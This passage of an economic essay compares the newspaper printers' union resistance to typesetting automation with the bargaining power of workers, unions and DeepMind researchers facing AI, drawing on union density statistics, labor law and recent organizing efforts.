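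The evidence is weakest that it mattered whether a publisher had profits to share. The main case is the New York Post, which was short of money when it gave up its computer. But at the Los Angeles Times, 50 jobs at New York's wage of $145 a week would have cost about $377,000 a year, while the computer's rent was about $60,000. Even a publisher who gave up half the wage savings would have kept nearly $130,000 a year after rent. The Post was probably smaller and would have saved less, but the computer may still have been worth having on the union's terms.

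Employers can also use profits to fight unions. Thomson's oil money let it keep The Times closed for nearly a year, and Murdoch's earnings helped him build the Wapping plant.

### Who paid for the delay

Publishers bore the most direct costs. Based on the Los Angeles figures, nine years without the computer would have cost a paper with 100 typesetters a little under $3 million. This estimate is probably too high because it ignores the wages of the typists who punched the tape. The strike of 1962-63 cost the nine affected papers an average of more than $5 million each, after subtracting the wages and benefits they did not pay. For all but the largest papers, accepting a veto was probably cheaper than another strike.

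The effect on readers was less visible. Time described a new system that let editors add stories until 15 minutes before the presses started, rather than an hour. Readers of papers without such a system got slightly older news. Companies can also pass higher labor costs on to customers. Norwegian manufacturers passed on the entire increase, and Dodini and colleagues estimate that by 2014 the country's prices would have been 2.7 to 5.9 percent lower without the change in union subsidies. New York's papers probably had less room to raise prices, since they lost readers when two of them doubled theirs in 1963.

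Among workers, the largest cost of union protection fell on people who had not yet entered the trade. Huetsch estimated, using a model of the American labor market, that where unions were weak, automation cost some workers already in routine jobs the equivalent of a permanent 10 percent cut in their spending. Strong unions reduced the loss for existing workers by up to 4 percentage points and increased it for new entrants by up to 2. The entrants lost less than the existing workers gained because they could choose another occupation before spending years learning a routine one. But their arrival pushed down wages in the other occupations, so some of the cost fell on people whose jobs automation had not threatened.

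## Do workers facing AI have comparable power?

New York's printers could delay new machines for years because nearly all of them belonged to one union and newspapers could not publish without them. Few workers whose jobs AI is changing have either advantage, and AI is also harder for a union to keep out than a typesetting machine was.

### How many workers have a union

In the United States, union density was 10 percent in 2025, half its level in 1983. The table compares this with the latest figures for Britain and Germany. The American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) and the British ones from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026). For Germany, union density comes from Eckle's *Regionale Verankerung der Gewerkschaften in Deutschland* (2026) and collective bargaining coverage from Statistikamt Nord's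 *Tarifbindung in Hamburg 2025* (2026).

| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, 2025 | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union density | 10.0% | 22.4% | 14.8 to 16.6% (2023) |
| Private sector | 5.9% | 12.1% | n/a |
| Public sector | 32.9% | 48.5% | n/a |
| Coverage by collective agreements | 11.2% of workers | 39.9% of jobs | 49% of employees (2025) |

The coverage figures are only roughly comparable. The British figure comes from employers. In a separate survey of employees, only 26.1 percent said that a union agreement affected their pay and conditions. The department thinks some workers may not know how their employer sets their terms.

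Germany has the widest collective agreement coverage of the three, but it is shrinking. Böckler Impuls (2025) reports that the share of employees in firms with an industry agreement, like the printers' agreement of 1978, fell from 67 percent in 1996 to 41 percent in 2024. German unions now put much of their effort into bringing employers back under collective agreements. WSI (2026), a German research institute, reports that workers in more than one in four industrial actions in 2025 were trying to win a collective agreement from their company. Open-ended strikes across a whole industry have become rare.

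In the United States, union density is low in most of the occupations that AI affects most, which consist largely of writing, calculating and programming. All the figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the pay figures are for full-time workers.

| Occupation | Density, 2025 | Weekly pay, union members | Weekly pay, non-union | Change in employment, 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
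| Computer and mathematical | 3.7% | $1,665 | $2,045 | +5.2% |
| Business and financial | 4.7% | $1,564 | $1,657 | -0.7% |
| Arts, media and sports | 6.6% | $2,032 | $1,387 | +1.4% |
| Legal | 7.3% | $1,791 | $1,984 | +3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.7% | $1,145 | $963 | +4.4% |
| All occupations | 10.0% | $1,404 | $1,174 | +1.5% |

Union members in computing earn less than non-union workers in the field, probably in part because many of them work for governments. This gives programmers little reason to join a union, though it doesn't show that unions lower pay. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, adds that technology companies have long paid well and given their staff stock options.

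Britain's professionals have a much higher union density, at 33.9 percent. But that group includes teachers, and education is the most unionized part of the British economy, so the figure is probably a poor guide to union membership among software developers or accountants.

Low density limits what unions could do to the pace of AI even if they all won strong contracts. Suppose every American union with a private-sector contract delayed AI by two years. Those contracts cover 6.8 percent of private-sector workers, so the average delay across the private sector would be

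0.068 × 24 months = 1.6 months

or about seven weeks. In the public sector, where contracts cover 36.4 percent of workers, the same calculation gives nearly nine months. Union rules could therefore slow AI most in government, although American federal employees may not legally strike.

### A machine that nobody has to install

A publisher who wanted Linotypes had to order them, wait for delivery, find room for them and train people to run them. Each step gave the union time to object. An employer can buy AI as an online service and start using it the same day, and the supplier can later improve the service without the employer ordering anything new. A contract clause that takes effect when the employer introduces new technology may not cover those improvements.

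The low price also changes what a union gains by demanding a share of the savings. Suppose an AI subscription costs $2,400 a year and saves a tenth of the time of an employee who costs $80,000, which is worth $8,000. If the union took half of that, the employer would still gain $1,600, whereas the same demand made the New York Post give up its computer in 1965. Demanding a share of the savings from AI would therefore do little to slow adoption, but it could raise money for the workers, though the union would have difficulty proving how much time the tool saved.

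Employees can also use AI without being asked. Printers did not bring their own Linotypes to work, but anyone with a browser can have a chatbot draft a report. A union that banned this would have to police its own members, many of whom like the help. Printers at the Daily News had trouble enforcing their jurisdiction once reporters had terminals, and a chatbot on a personal phone is much harder to detect.

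AI affects many occupations, while each typesetting machine threatened mainly one craft. No single union can therefore claim the work done with AI, as the ITU claimed the work done at the Linotype keyboard. But workers in many trades now have a reason to support each other's demands on AI, whereas the printers lost in 1974 partly because the pressmen and drivers had little at stake.

Contracts also last much longer than any particular version of the technology. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the length of task an AI agent can finish doubles every six months. (An agent is an AI program that carries out a task of many steps by itself.) Over a four-year contract like those the Hollywood unions signed in 2026, the length would grow by a factor of

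2^(48/6) = 256

so an agent that could do an hour's work on the day of signing could do more than six weeks' work by the end. New York's printers could safely sign for eleven years in 1974 because they already knew the new machines could replace them. Workers bargaining over AI do better with short contracts, or with a clause that reopens the talks when the technology changes.

The most serious difference is that strikes may give workers less leverage when AI can do part of their jobs. Chicago's publishers needed typists and engravers to get through the 1947 printers' strike, and Murdoch needed a secret plant. An employer whose staff write, code or answer customers may already pay for software that can do part of their work. The software only has to work well enough for the employer to hold out until the strikers give in. Nurses, dockworkers and hotel cleaners have more leverage because AI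 cannot yet do the physical part of their jobs.

### Barnett's factors applied to AI

The first of Barnett's five factors for how much skill a machine displaces is how fast it spreads. This factor is unfavorable to workers facing AI, because no factory has to build a machine for each user.

Workers facing AI also have a harder time moving to other work than the compositors did. A compositor displaced by the Linotype could look for hand work in a small town or take up a trade the machine did not affect. A copywriter who moves into marketing or customer service may find AI there too.

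Demand varies greatly between occupations. Cheaper software may lead companies to order much more of it, as cheaper typesetting led publishers to add pages. Consistent with this, U.S. employment in computer and mathematical occupations grew by 5.2 percent in 2025, more than three times as fast as employment overall. Employment in office and administrative support, where one might have expected an early decline, also grew quickly. But these are one-year changes from a survey that missed a month during the government shutdown, and the agents of 2026 are more capable than the tools of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of what happens next.

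How much labor AI saves, and how much it still needs the old skill, depend on the task. Where a person still has to define the problem and check the result, AI resembles the Linotype, which needed the operator's old knowledge. Where nobody checks, it is more like the Owens bottle machine. Politico's unreviewed AI summaries show that an employer may skip the checking before the tool is good enough, displacing skilled work sooner than the technology requires.

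Beginners have the most to lose if AI takes over the simpler tasks on which they used to learn. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of employees under 25 grew 0.4 percent in 2025, while the number aged 25 and over grew 1.6 percent. That gap is consistent with weaker entry-level hiring, but the figures cover every kind of job, including those in restaurants and shops, and the number of young people may have changed too. Only 4.7 percent of workers under 25 belong to a union, so the people most exposed to a hiring freeze are the least likely to have a union that would object.

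Even a union that does object may get only part of what it wants. The University of Toronto planned to save $20 million by not replacing staff who left, and more than 6,100 employees prepared to strike this fall. AI became a larger part of the talks over the summer. Wexler reports that the final contract strengthened job protection and added a letter of intent on AI, which recognizes the need for AI training, for monitoring AI's impact on administrative work, and for human judgment in reviewing employment decisions. It offers no outright protection from the technology.

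### What the law lets unions do

American employers must bargain in good faith with a recognized union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. It is less clear whether they must bargain over a decision to automate. In *Fibreboard* (1964) the Supreme Court required a company to bargain before it replaced its own maintenance workers with a contractor's. In *First National Maintenance* (1981) it held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business, only over the effects on the employees, and it left automation for future cases. Giving employees' tasks to an AI service looks more like hiring a contractor than closing part of a business, so a union would have a reasonable argument that the employer must bargain over the decision.

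Winning that argument would not stop the employer for long. The law requires bargaining but not agreement, and after a genuine deadlock the employer may put its last offer into effect. Many contracts also let management make decisions about equipment on its own. An employer whose workers have no union has no duty to bargain.

American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions. The Taft-Hartley Act also forbids secondary strikes, so newspaper employees could not lawfully picket an AI company's other customers to make it stop supplying their publisher. They may still bargain with their own employer to keep their work. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld a contract under which carpenters refused to hang doors that a factory had already cut, because the rule protected work the carpenters had always done. A clause that kept AI out of a newsroom's own writing might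 be upheld for the same reason.

The National Labor Relations Board enforces these rules, and it has been unreliable. After President Trump dismissed a member in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year and could not decide cases. The Senate restored the quorum that December by confirming two new members. Even a working board can't fine an employer that refuses to bargain. It can order the company to start talks and make up lost wages, but by then the company may have reorganized a department around the tool.

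German works councils have a stronger right over technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing such technology, and a conciliation committee decides if they can't agree. Most workplace AI keeps some record of what its users do, so the rule covers many tools that managers did not buy for surveillance. Since 2021, councils have also been able to call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

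A Hamburg labor court showed the limit of this right in January 2024, when it refused a works council's request that an employer stop staff from using ChatGPT. The court refused because employees used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did there. The right also covers monitoring rather than jobs, so a council cannot veto a tool just because it makes people redundant. A council can still use the right to bargain for other things, since the employer wants a quick agreement.

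### Proposals to strengthen workers' hand

The fullest recent case for stronger unions is *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders wrote for the Economic Policy Institute in November 2026, as part of a series produced with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and other groups. They argue that employers are deploying AI in a labor market already tilted against workers, who need "countervailing power". They say that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them act on what they know. As Poydock and Sanders point out, unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, although most of the clauses signed since 2023 leave the employer free to cut jobs.

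They recommend strengthening collective bargaining through laws like the PRO Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate did not. The bill would introduce fines for employers that break labor law, ban the permanent replacement of strikers, legalize secondary strikes, and send a first contract to arbitration if the two sides can't agree.

The ban on replacing strikers would protect them less than it appears to, because it doesn't cover software. A publisher that used AI and a few managers to keep operating during a strike would not have hired anyone, so it would not break the ban. Allowing secondary strikes could matter more, since legal limits on them helped prevent the wholesalers' boycott that might have won the Wapping dispute for the unions. Arbitration of first contracts would help new unions like those at McClatchy, because employers can otherwise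 prolong talks for a year or more.

Employers object that secondary strikes injure companies with no part in the dispute, and that an outside arbitrator should not set the terms on which a business runs. Changing the law also may not bring membership back. The OECD reports that average union density in its member countries fell from 30 percent in 1985 to 15 percent in 2024, and coverage by collective agreements from 47 to 33.6 percent. The decline happened under very different labor laws, so hostile American law can explain only part of it. But density held steady in Norway and rose in Belgium and Iceland.

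Industry-wide bargaining would ease employers' fear of losing business to firms that accept no limits on AI. But employers can escape an agreement by leaving their association, as some German printers did, unless the law extends it to everyone. In the United States, antitrust law also limits such bargaining. In *Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that the miners' union had accepted rapid mechanization from the large operators and agreed to impose wages that small mines could not afford. The Supreme Court ruled that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it conspires with one group of employers to impose terms on others. Unions and large firms that jointly tried to impose AI rules on smaller firms might face the same claim.

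State laws can cover workers who have no union. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025 that also required human review of some of these decisions, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that its notice rules would apply even to harmless tools. Both measures concern AI that helps managers judge workers, and neither would delay AI that does the workers' own tasks, which is the use most like a typesetting machine.

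### The case against slowing adoption

Many economists would rather compensate workers than delay a useful technology. Suppose an AI system would save a company $10 million a year and displace 100 people who earn $80,000 each. Delaying the system for a year would cost the company $10 million, while deploying it immediately and paying the workers a year's wages would cost $8 million. The company does better by paying, and the workers, who would have lost their jobs a year later anyway, get the same money without having to work that year.

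The unions' best answer is that nobody will offer the $8 million unless the workers could cause the delay. New York's printers probably won jobs for life because they could still have shut down the Times, so a right to delay can be worth having even if a union never uses it. For people without that right, compensation has to come from the government. The first brief in the Economic Policy Institute's series proposes stronger unemployment insurance, which would reach non-union workers too but give them no say in how their employer uses AI.

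A slower pace also lets attrition replace some layoffs. If 7.5 percent of an occupation's workers leave each year, as at the Washington Post, attrition can shrink it by 20 percent in a little under three years without layoffs. If AI removed the same 20 percent within a year, employers would have to dismiss about one worker in eight. Slower automation would still shift much of the loss to newcomers, as Barnett warned, and they may have fewer other occupations to turn to if AI affects many at once.

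Employers add that if a company waits, it will lose customers to one that doesn't. That argument is strong for a single firm but weaker for an industry, a hospital system or a government. Employers also object that the technology changes too fast for rules, but rapid change is a reason for caution too. If managers don't know what a tool will do, they can find out cheaply by running a trial with the people who will use it.

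### Do AI researchers have the typesetters' position?

Everything so far concerns deployment, meaning the use of AI at work. Rules on deployment affect the development of new models only indirectly, by reducing what AI companies can earn, and agreements that cover a small minority of workers will not reduce those earnings by much. The people who build the models could slow development directly.

The most advanced attempt to organize them is at Google DeepMind in London. It began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons, according to WIRED reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Staff object in particular to contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, according to the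 union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Only existing members voted, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionize.

Google refused voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this began a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. The staff were not satisfied, and a union official told WIRED that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith from the outset. On November 12 the Communication Workers and Unite unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

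Earlier that month, however, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

Steinhorn, who interviewed organizers and writes sympathetically about them, says the union will represent 1,200 people if more of them vote yes than no. The organizers hope that over half will vote. If exactly half did, 301 yes votes would win recognition, but that would be a much weaker basis for a strike than Big Six's nearly unanimous vote in 1962.

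#### What a recognized union could demand

The staff want "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", including a right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons. The organizers say DeepMind's management has replied that staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports management. According to the government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, the legal right to recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, but the committee can't make it.

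A recognized union might still get further indirectly, by asking for a right to decline projects as part of each employee's terms of work and striking for it if enough members agreed. A strike aimed openly at Google's military customers would be legally riskier, because British law protects strikes only in disputes between workers and their own employer over matters connected with their work.

#### Scarce skills without a daily deadline

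Like the typesetters, DeepMind's researchers have scarce skills, perhaps even scarcer ones. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing people and has had no layoffs in years. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the military contracts, thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, because systems like Gemini, Google's AI model, need continuous maintenance.

The comparison seems only partly right. A newspaper lost its whole product on the first day of a strike. A model that is already running would go on answering users, at least for a while, and Google has engineers in other countries who could maintain it. A strike would mainly delay the next model. In a close race that delay could hurt the company, but the harm would build up over weeks, and strikers would need savings or a strike fund to last that long.

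A strike at one company would not slow the whole field much either. Big Six could close every major paper in New York at once, but if DeepMind's London staff stopped work, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories would carry on. The organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will follow their example in Britain, but staff at the two companies' much larger American offices would also need to unionize before a joint stoppage could affect the pace of development.

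The researchers also have different aims from the printers, who wanted to protect their work from a machine. DeepMind's organizers want to decide who can use the AI they build. A union could win that without slowing AI, since the researchers would spend their time on other projects.

Other Google employees have made demands closer to the printers'. In July, nearly 100 rallied outside the company's California headquarters and delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). Amid layoffs and Google's shift to AI, the employees asked the company to offer voluntary departures before dismissing anyone and to guarantee severance. Google has no contract with them requiring it to respond.

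DeepMind's organizers do share the printers' timing problem. They told Steinhorn that staff should unionize now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too.
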